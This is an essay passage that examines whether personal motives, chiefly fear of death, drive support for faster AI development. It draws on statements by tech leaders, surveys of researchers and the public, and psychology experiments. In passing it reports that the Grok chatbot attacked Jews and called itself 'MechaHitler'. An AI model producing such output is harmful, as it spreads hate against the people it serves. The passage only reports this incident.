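On 9 July 2025, Elon Musk presented Grok 4, a new model from his company xAI. He said AI would most likely be good for humanity (Hetzner, 2025). He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because even then "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025; Scientific American, 2025).

Musk's remark sounds like the blog commenter's in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Musk didn't say he wanted AI to arrive sooner. Someone who thought superintelligence was unstoppable could hope to see it arrive and still wish it would arrive later. His remark suggests that curiosity makes the danger easier for him to live with, but it doesn't show that he would increase the danger to satisfy his curiosity.

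Musk's record on AI safety is mixed. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause (Kahn, 2023). Less than four months later he launched xAI (Pastis, 2023). The company released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The day before Grok 4's release, Grok had attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler".

Hetzner thinks Musk put speed before safety because he was eager to catch up with Altman and overtake him. If that is right, rivalry explains more about xAI's pace than curiosity does, because someone who only wanted to see superintelligence could let Altman build it.

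Many scientists have a quieter curiosity. Amodei told Big Technology that when he was at school during the dot-com boom, he had no interest in making websites and wanted to discover "fundamental scientific truth". Greg Diamos, who worked with him at Baidu, said the most significant discovery he had seen in his life was that AI improves predictably with more data, more computing power and larger models.

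Curiosity of this kind doesn't have to favour speed. A researcher who wants to understand how a model works may prefer years to study it before the next one arrives. But if she also wants to be the first to make a discovery, a rival's progress gives her a reason to hurry.

### Money and control

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of the company's original commitment to safety. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children after his death.

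Witnesses under oath have a strong reason not to lie, but they can still describe an opponent as unfavorably as possible. Musk and Altman were also running competing companies by then. If Altman's account is accurate, Musk was thinking about who would control AI after he died. That is also a personal motive, but living longer would do little to satisfy it.

The trial also brought out entries from Brockman's private journal. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that the judge quoted the journal in a January 2026 order. Brockman also wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' freedom to choose and the economics. When he testified in May 2026, his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's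 Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

Brockman had little reason to flatter himself in a private journal, so in that respect it is better evidence than an interview. But Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to pick out the most damaging lines. The entries show that Brockman thought about becoming very rich and about getting free of Musk, but not which mattered more to him, or whether either mattered more than what he hoped AI would do for the world.

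He wrote about his wife's diagnosis more than six years later. Both motives may be real, but if another company were about to build a safe medical AI first, only the second would give him a reason to speed up.

### What self-reports cannot show

This kind of evidence misses leaders who keep their reasons to themselves. Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI leaders want speed mainly in order to survive, but only three admit it, and that, to sound bold, six of the other 80 say they plan to live for ever. An observer would count nine leaders with the motive, wrongly including six and missing 17. With different numbers, the count could just as easily be too high.

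Journalists also tend to pick out the most striking remarks. Musk's wish to be alive to see the outcome was a single sentence in a product launch, but it became the headline of Hetzner's article. Hetzner opens the article by recalling that Thiel had struggled two weeks earlier to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel's pause in the interview might reveal a disturbing belief, or he might just have been looking for a precise answer.

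The audience also matters. Amodei brought up his father's death while answering people who said he wanted to slow AI down. An AI company would also be glad for customers and recruits to hear that story, though that doesn't make it false. Kurzweil has built much of his public reputation on predictions about defeating death, so he risks little by admitting that he hopes to benefit.

In these statements, Amodei, Brockman, Simo, Kurzweil, Altman, Thiel and Musk do not say that they would risk everyone's life to lengthen their own. This may be because hardly anyone in their position would accept such a risk, or because those who would accept it are prudent enough not to say so.

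Colleagues who have worked together for years can still disagree about one another's sincerity, so someone reading AI leaders' interviews is unlikely to settle the question. Amodei worked at OpenAI for about four years and says he left because he no longer trusted that its leaders were sincere. An OpenAI spokesperson told Big Technology that the company had always believed AI should benefit everyone.

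Most of these leaders would profit from faster AI whatever they hoped it would do for their health, which makes their motives harder to judge. Even support for a pause can be ambiguous. Musk appeared to favor restraint when he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but the pause would also have helped a newcomer catch up with OpenAI. That doesn't prove he signed for that reason.

Amodei has called for more people who are "willing to go against their interest". A leader who did so would give better evidence of his reasons than his statements can. For example, a founder who says he wants AI only to cure his daughter could offer to let a safer rival take the lead, if the rival would produce the cure just as soon. If he refused, he would probably have another reason for wanting to be first.

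## Surveys of researchers and the public on the speed of AI

Surveys collect anonymous answers from thousands of people who have no company to promote. They suggest that AI researchers favor fast AI development much more than the public does, but pollsters have mostly asked people how fast they want AI to develop without asking why.

### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers about pace, conducted in October 2023. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 of the 18,459 with working email addresses replied (15 per cent). One question was which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

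| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Among the researchers surveyed, 38 per cent wanted faster progress in AI and 35 per cent wanted slower progress. Many of those who wanted faster progress probably saw some danger in it. The median researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent, and even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half put it at 5 per cent or more. Seventy per cent also thought society should give safety research a higher priority, so at least about 8 per cent must have wanted both faster AI and more work on safety.

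The wording makes these answers poor evidence about personal motives. A researcher who mainly wants to beat a rival laboratory gains nothing if every project speeds up equally, so the desire for glory probably explains few of the answers. The answers may not reflect a wish to survive either, because the question was about humanity's future. A 65-year-old researcher who hoped that AI would save her life could truthfully answer "somewhat slower" and still want faster progress for herself.

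Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the scenarios didn't make clear what the imagined AI could do. That objection applies more to the risk estimates than to the question about pace. A bigger problem with the pace question is that "current speed" meant the speed in 2023. Someone who wanted somewhat faster progress then may since have seen it speed up more than they wanted.

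Newer studies of experts have focused on danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers disagreed about what governments or companies should do about it, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these views are, but they show that some people who build AI also fear how fast it might advance.

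Some people probably want faster AI because they don't believe it is dangerous. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may have made the others worry, or people who were already worried may have looked for the arguments.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mentions an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies had signed by August 2026. The signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The list of signatures includes only those who agreed to sign, so it doesn't show how many of their colleagues would like to go faster.

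### The public

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and very few think it is moving too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent said the pace was about right, 2 per cent said it was too slow and 16 per cent were not sure. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from a Fox News poll of voters, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May. The polling centre AP-NORC published the newest figures in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026.

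| Poll | Too fast | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% | 8% |

Two per cent of American adults is roughly five million people and 8 per cent is roughly 20 million, so the difference matters when counting those who want faster AI. Some of the 33 per cent who said in the Fox News poll that the pace was about right could also be counted, because AI was already advancing very quickly in 2026.

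The 8 per cent of Americans and the 38 per cent of researchers are not directly comparable, because the two groups answered quite different questions three years apart. The researchers chose the pace that would make them most hopeful for humanity, while the public judged the pace at the time. The gap is so large that researchers are probably keener on speed, but the surveys can't establish by how much.

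The wording and order of survey questions can also push people towards caution or speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. A man who wanted faster AI because he had cancer would have had to choose between caution and speed for a patriotic reason he might not share. In the survey for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people estimated the chance of human extinction shortly before saying whether to accelerate AI, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. Thinking about extinction first may have made some of them more cautious.

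Polls about pausing AI development show a similar preference for caution. After the open letter of March 2023, YouGov found that about 60 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and about 20 per cent opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, published a poll in October 2025 in which 64 per cent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but pollsters who don't have found similar results.

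Americans have also become more concerned about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021, while the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 per cent. In November 2026, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five.

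People who expect great things from AI don't necessarily want it sooner. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it. According to ScienceBlog, 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive effect also wanted more regulation. Like Greg Brockman, who hopes for a great deal from AI, they may think good rules could help it advance.

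Attitudes differ a lot between countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services excited only 29 per cent of Britons and made 62 per cent nervous, compared with an average of 50 per cent made nervous across all the countries.

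This pattern only loosely fits Bostrom's suggestion that people in poorer countries have more reason to hurry, because someone can be excited about a translation app without wanting superintelligence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that people in Southeast Asia, who are the most optimistic about AI, have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. They may be hopeful because they expect their governments to keep it under control.

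### Are older people in more of a hurry?

There is no sign in the polls that older people are the most impatient for AI, as they should be if people thought only of their own survival, since they are the most likely to die during a wait. In YouGov's survey of late May and early June 2026, 28 per cent of Americans under 45 thought AI was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 per cent of older Americans. Majorities in every age group thought it was moving too quickly. Only 1 per cent of all adults called it too slow, which is about 15 people in a sample of 1,500, too few to compare by age.

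A greater fear of extinction doesn't seem to explain older people's caution. When Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presented a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, 32 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 said yes, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 65 and over. If older Americans are similar, they are less comfortable with the pace of AI even though they are less worried about extinction and have less time to wait for the benefits.

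Young people's enthusiasm for AI is mixed with worry, however. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI that year. Semafor reports that in the same survey, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. Across the countries in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI and also the most likely to be excited. Young people probably have more to gain and more to lose from AI, since they are likely to use it more and have their careers ahead of them.

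Age is also a poor substitute for health. In the model, a 35-year-old with a fatal illness should be in more of a hurry than a fit 70-year-old, but pollsters seldom report opinions about AI by state of health. The overall results still limit how many sick people can find AI too slow. If one American adult in ten is seriously ill, and Pew Research Center is right that 2 per cent of adults find AI too slow, then at most a fifth of the seriously ill do, even if no healthy person agrees with them. The 8 per cent in the AP-NORC poll would allow up to four-fifths, so sick people could still be much more impatient than everyone else.

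### How much risk people would accept

The choice in an Australian survey is much closer to the one in the models. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 933 Australians surveyed would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Bostrom's model applies to this offer if we assume that a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years and a catastrophe would kill everyone. If the risk of death rises realistically with age, a selfish person with 40 years left should accept the delay, which would add about 36 years to her life expectancy. A selfish person with ten years left should strongly oppose it, because he has less than an even chance of surviving the delay and would lose about half of his 1,330 expected years. The delay stops being in a person's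 selfish interest at around age 50.

More than two in five Australian adults are over 50. If the sample matched the population, at least half of the respondents over 50 must have supported the delay, even if every younger respondent did too. Hardly anyone now over 50 would live another 50 years, but most respondents also supported delays of that length, apparently including many who would not live to see them end.

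Half of the survey's respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. For a person with 40 years left who counts only her own years, this is an excellent trade, since the risk would take away about seven months on average and the longer lifespan would add 20 years.

Häggström predicted that an ordinary person would answer this sort of question with an obscenity. About half of the Australians gave answers close to the rejection he expected, but the other half were apparently open to a risk of at least 1 per cent. We cannot tell whether the benefit to the whole planet or the extra years of life attracted them, because the offer combined the two.

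People's safety standards seem to depend heavily on whether a question mentions benefits. In the same survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1 per cent risk is 300,000 times higher. Some respondents must therefore have expected AI to be as safe as an airliner in one answer and accepted a far greater risk in another. I would not put much trust in any single figure people give for acceptable risk.

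For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national-security practitioners recruited through professional networks, 87 per cent of whom had worked for the US government. They asked respondents to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and to say what level of risk they would accept while still pushing for American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable.

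These practitioners were weighing a disaster far smaller than extinction against a benefit to their country, so we can infer little from their answers about how they would trade danger for extra years of life. The 61 per cent also includes anyone who thought no risk was acceptable, even if they believed the danger was very small. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey, and people already interested in AI risk may have been more likely to take part. Still, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that their respondents were deeply split over how much risk to accept, so even members of one profession would find it hard to agree on a pass mark for safety tests.

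### Why the models and the polls disagree

The most likely explanation is that most people aren't thinking of superintelligence when a pollster asks about AI. They may be thinking of chatbots, their children's homework or their electricity bills. In a poll described by RealClearPolling, 29 per cent of respondents chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 per cent chose job losses. An 80-year-old woman who says AI is moving too fast may never have considered whether it could cure her arthritis.

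Many people would also doubt that AI could greatly lengthen their lives, and some wouldn't want it to. In *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, although 68 per cent thought most other people would say yes. Only a quarter expected the average American to live that long by 2050. Pew did not mention AI or any danger to others in its question, and progress since 2013 may have changed some minds.

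But disbelief would have to be almost total to make the models fit. Suppose the man with ten years left thinks superintelligence has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving him 1,400 more years, and otherwise would not lengthen his life at all. If he simply maximised his expected years, he should still oppose the ten-year delay in the Australian survey. Most people ignore a chance that small, and they may be wise to, since letting it outweigh everything else could justify almost any gamble.

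Concern for children and grandchildren would explain why people support delays they won't live through. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People may therefore want to slow AI down for their grandchildren's sake, but they are probably thinking more about schooling, mental health and first jobs than about the end of the world.

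*Beliefs about the end of humanity* nonetheless found, in five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, that people considered preventing human extinction a priority that deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent. People can rate an issue as very important in a survey and still be unlikely to attend a meeting about it.

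Distrust of companies also matters. Only 23 per cent of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI was safe, and according to Semafor only 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. A person who distrusts the developers may suspect that the danger is greater than they admit, or that any cure for ageing will go to the rich. She might change her mind about speed if a public laboratory ran the project and guaranteed her the treatment, whereas someone who objected to living for centuries would not.

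### Asking about the motive

None of the questions about pace described above asks whether people want AI sooner for their own or their families' sake. The 8 per cent of Americans who think AI is moving too slowly could include cancer patients, investors, people who fear China and people frustrated with their chatbot. The Australian question about longer lives comes closest, but it doesn't separate the respondent's own life from other people's.

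Surveys could start by asking people directly whether they would endanger everyone to live longer, although some would be embarrassed to say yes. To avoid requiring that admission, researchers could run an experiment. They could describe a superintelligence that would cure ageing but carry a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, and ask whether to launch it now or wait ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5 per cent. Respondents would be randomly assigned to groups. The first group would read that the cure would work for everybody, and the second that it would work for everybody except them, because of a rare genetic trait. If fewer people in the second group wanted to launch now, the difference would suggest how many had been thinking of their own survival. A third group could read that the cure would work for them but not for their parents or children.

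Such an experiment would need many people if few of them wanted speed. Suppose that 8 per cent of the public would launch now, and that a quarter of those would change their minds if they couldn't benefit. The experiment would need about 2,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop from 8 to 6 per cent. If 38 per cent of AI researchers wanted to launch now and a quarter of those changed their minds, fewer than 400 in each group would be enough. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents in 2023, so a survey of that size could test for the motive among AI researchers.

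## Whether fear of death shapes beliefs about technology

Polls can compare the views of old and young people, but they can't show whether thinking about death changes how anyone feels about AI. Psychologists have a standard method for studying the effects of such thoughts. They ask half of their participants to write about the emotions that their own death arouses and what will happen to them when they die. The other half write about dental pain, which is unpleasant but doesn't usually bring death to mind. Everyone then rates their mood, which gives conscious thoughts of death time to fade, before answering the study's main questions.

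Most of these experiments test terror management theory, which holds that people control their fear of death by believing that some part of them will live on, whether in heaven or through their children, work or country. A reminder of death should therefore strengthen these beliefs. If hopes for technology also help control this fear, a reminder should strengthen those hopes too, especially in people who don't expect an afterlife.

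### Reminders of death

Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether reminders of death affect support for medicine that would postpone death indefinitely, in *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*. Among the less religious participants, a reminder of death reduced belief in an afterlife and increased support for life extension. An essay that made life extension sound plausible had the same two effects.

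This experiment comes closest of these to the personal motive for wanting faster AI. But it was about medicine, and nobody had to accept a risk to the rest of the world in exchange. Someone who becomes more enthusiastic about longevity drugs after thinking about death might want more money for biology and have no opinion about superintelligence.

*Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on whether the prospect of life extension calms people. The researchers reminded 110 American students of death, then gave each an article on life extension, life after death or teleportation. The students then completed word fragments, such as COFF followed by two blanks, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Men who had read about life extension produced an average of 1.6 death-related words, compared with 2.7 for men who had read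 about the afterlife and 2.1 for those who had read about teleportation.

The paper's abstract describes this as a significant reduction compared with the control condition, but the difference from the neutral article, which was about teleportation, was not statistically significant. Only 34 men took part, about 11 per article. Women showed no clear difference, and religiosity didn't alter the effect of the articles, although the researchers had expected it to.

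Other experiments have measured faith in progress. *Things will get better* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2009) found that people who had thought about death were more inclined to reject an essay calling human progress an illusion. According to Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?*, the first and most central of the paper's three experiments had 33 participants, all women. An experiment that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation.

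In his thesis, *Start making sense*, Rutjens (2012) measured expectations of moral and technological progress separately, and his result counts against the idea that fear of death drives enthusiasm for technology. He asked 276 Dutch adults to move a slider between −10 (decline) and +10 (progress) to show what they expected over the next decade. Among the less religious, a reminder of death raised expectations of moral progress by about two points. It had no significant effect on expectations of technological progress, whether people were religious or not. *A march to a better world?* (2016), a journal article, reports the same pattern.

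More than 92 per cent of the Dutch participants already expected technology to advance, but most could still have moved the slider much further. The survey was too small to rule out a modest effect. I estimate from its figures that a reminder of death could have raised less religious people's expectations of technology by as much as a point and a half without being detected. Participants also reported what they expected technology to do, not how fast they wanted it to move.

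Rutjens mentions earlier work in which people who felt they had little control over their lives became more confident in both kinds of progress. A lack of control might fit the case of a patient with an incurable disease better than fear of death does, because she has lost control of what happens to her and a laboratory racing towards a cure may give her some of it back.

### The replication record

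All of these findings rely on a method that has done badly in larger tests. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) had 21 laboratories repeat a well-known 1994 experiment in which Americans who imagined their own death expressed more pro-American views than those who imagined watching television. With 2,220 participants, they couldn't reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from experts in the theory.

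In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues give the project's final estimate as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Three critics, including Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, disputed this, arguing that the original plan required at least 40 people in each condition. When they counted only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found the effect. Hoogeveen and her colleagues then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of the results favoured no effect.

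If a reminder of death shifted people's attitudes to AI by 0.17 standard deviations, the top of that range, the share of Americans who find AI too slow would rise from 8 per cent to about 11 per cent, assuming attitudes follow a normal distribution. A shift of 0.07 would raise it to about 9 per cent. Detecting an effect of 0.07 reliably takes about 3,200 people in each group, far more than any of the experiments on life extension or progress had.

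*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) also reported several replication attempts, and their pooled effect did not differ significantly from zero. The theory's claim that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it in an experiment with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. The theory's next claim, that those thoughts change what people believe, is doubtful.

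*Meaning in Science as a Response to Existential Threat* (Zarzeczna and Preston, 2025) is the best recent test of whether thinking about death changes how people view science. A 2013 experiment with 60 people had suggested that non-religious people put more faith in science after thinking about death. Zarzeczna and Preston fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, then analysed responses from 697 non-religious Britons and Americans to measure whether they found meaning and a sense of connection in science. On a seven-point scale, those who had written about death scored 4.61 and those who had written about dental pain scored 4.52, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

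In their written answers, only 35 per cent of those asked about death described feeling anxious about it, and 29 per cent said they weren't afraid. More people (56 per cent) were anxious about the dentist. The result barely changed when the researchers left out everyone who had denied being afraid.

The experiments give very little support to the idea that ordinary reminders of death make people keener on technology. They don't rule out that fear of death influences some people's views. A five-minute writing task, for which participants were paid £1.50, is a much weaker reminder of death than a cancer diagnosis, and someone who has dreaded death since childhood may have formed their views long before taking part in an experiment.

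### How bad people think extinction would be

The personal case for speed is also stronger for people who don't think extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people hold this view with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. A person who picks the last two thinks extinction is uniquely bad.

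The researchers varied what people read beforehand. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose main cause is reducing existential risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
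| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and his colleagues think people focus on the immediate victims and forget the future unless someone mentions it. The zebra result supports this, since people presumably grieve less for individual zebras and think more about the species. The sterility result is weaker evidence because, among Americans, it did not differ significantly from the result for the basic version.

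The 23 per cent figure does not by itself show selfishness, because a selfish person and some altruists would give the same answer. A selfish woman with 40 years left would lose 32 of them on average in the smaller catastrophe, and only another eight if it killed everyone, so she would say the first difference was greater. An altruist who gave every living person's remaining years the same weight as her own would agree, because the losses are in the same proportion for humanity as a whole.

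We also can't tell from the answers how much people value humanity's survival. The selfish woman would switch to calling extinction uniquely bad if she valued humanity's survival at more than 24 extra years of her own life. The altruist would switch only if she valued it at more than 24 years for each of 8.2 billion people, or roughly 200 billion years of life. She could therefore care a great deal about future generations and still give the same answer as someone who cares only about herself.

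The version describing a wonderful future is more informative because few participants could have expected to enjoy much of that future themselves. In it, humanity lives on for a very long time without war, crime or sadness, though after the smaller catastrophe it first has to recover its numbers. In both countries, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was roughly 27 percentage points higher with this version than with a plain reminder to think long-term. People who promise that AI will bring a wonderful future may therefore be giving their audience a reason to be careful with it. Someone who hopes to live in that future could instead become less careful, but no participant had to choose between reaching it sooner and reaching it safely.

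People might also care less about the end of the world if they expect to live on after it. PsyPost describes experiments by Lifshin and others in which people who believed strongly in an immortal soul were more willing to accept an article predicting that the world would end. In the last experiment, which had 74 participants, the article placed the disaster 50 to 200 years away, so that their families would be safe from it. But people can believe a prediction without being content with it, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign belief in a soul, so something else may explain the difference. It is an open question whether hoping to live for centuries through technology would have a similar effect.

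### Messages about danger and messages about cures

An earlier question can change people's answers about extinction while barely changing their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the published version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other half. But when participants had to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, the two groups' preferences were almost the same.

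Another experiment gave some of its 568 participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most of them learned the method, but they gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group did. Their median estimate of its likelihood was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the untrained group. Teaching people about expected value would probably not turn them against risky AI.

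A promise of cures might do better because people already put healthcare first. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, healthcare came first and preventing extinction came sixth, just behind law and order. Yet no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether telling people about AI's medical benefits changes their support for regulation or a pause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested warnings about AI's dangers instead.

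Such an experiment would need to ask separately about medical AI and superintelligence. A man who reads that AI may cure Parkinson's disease could become more eager for drug-discovery software but remain just as willing to halt other AI development. If a survey asked him only whether "AI" should slow down, his answer would wrongly suggest that he opposes a pause.

### Forecasts and the forecaster's lifespan

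Fear of death might also affect when people expect the breakthrough to come. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that people who predicted that minds could be copied into computers tended to expect it around their own seventieth birthdays. The writer Kevin Kelly used the name "Maes-Garreau law", after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, for the idea that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just in time to save them.

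Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast fits the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive late in their own lifetimes. In 1999, when he was 51, he predicted human-level AI by 2029, the year he would turn 81. A single forecast could fit by chance, so a proper test needs many. If the law holds, younger forecasters should predict longer waits. A 30-year-old might say 50 years and a 60-year-old only 20.

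Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Where they knew a forecaster's age, they compared the predicted date with that person's expected date of death. These predictions did not cluster around the expected date of death, and only about a fifth fell close to it. By contrast, over a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

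That habit can easily be mistaken for the law. A 45-year-old who says "20 years" expects to be alive at 65 to see it, whether the forecast comes from fear of death or from picking a popular number. People who expect AI in 200 years are also less likely to write about it, so published forecasts include too many near dates.

Armstrong and Sotala's result counts against the law as Kelly stated it, but they could have missed a milder bias. Someone afraid of dying would want AI to arrive soon rather than at the last possible moment. If fear led everyone to shorten their forecasts by a quarter, for example, the predicted dates still wouldn't line up with the forecasters' deaths.

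Newer forecasts show that factors other than fear of death also affect the predicted dates. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers by Grace and her colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date was 2047. Researchers were, on average, hardly older by then, so fear of death is a poor explanation for the 13-year shift, although it could have influenced both forecasts equally. Short forecasts also make the law harder to test. If most people expect AI within ten years, a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old both expect to live to see it, and neither has to move the date forward to fit it within their lifetime.

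Wishful thinking about how dangerous AI is may be a more serious problem than wishful thinking about when it will arrive. A person who can't wait has a motive to believe that waiting is unnecessary, and could justify that belief by putting the risk at 2 per cent instead of 20, without changing their expected arrival date. To look for this bias, researchers would have to compare people's risk estimates with how much they personally hope to gain.

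### A study that would test the link

No published study appears to have measured technologists' fear of death and compared it with their views on AI policy. Claims that accelerationists or people campaigning for a pause are just afraid of dying are therefore guesses.

A good study might begin by asking 1,100 AI researchers about their gender, age, health, religion and fear of death, how dangerous they think AI is, and whether they expect it to lengthen their own lives. Gender should be included because men tend to be more favourable to life extension, a difference that Lifshin, Helm and colleagues tried to explain through religion and beliefs about the afterlife in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth*. Some weeks later, the same researchers would answer a seemingly unrelated survey about whether they would launch superintelligence now or wait ten years for it to become safer. A sample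 of that size could reliably detect a correlation as weak as about 0.1.

A correlation alone would be hard to interpret, because people who fear death may be anxious about many other things. So before the question about launching, half of the researchers would be asked to imagine that ordinary medicine was about to make ageing treatable, and the other half that it had stalled. If people are in a hurry because they want to survive, the first group should be more willing to wait, and the difference should be largest among those who fear death most. With 550 people in each group, the study could detect a fall from 38 to 30 per cent in the share who would launch now. It would need more people to detect whether the fall was larger among those who fear death most.

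Repeating the survey every year would test this more realistically than any writing exercise. Over five years, some of the researchers would become seriously ill or lose a parent, as Amodei did before he turned to biology. Analysts could compare their answers before and after with those of colleagues of the same age who had experienced neither.

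## How the view spreads in online communities

People who would speed up AI to save their own lives rarely admit it to an interviewer, but a few have done so on internet forums. The clearest case is *Saying the quiet part out loud*, a LessWrong post from 2 November 2023. Its author wanted the world to balance caution against recklessness so that AGI would arrive "in the last possible moment" to save the author and their loved ones from death.

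### An almost taboo opinion

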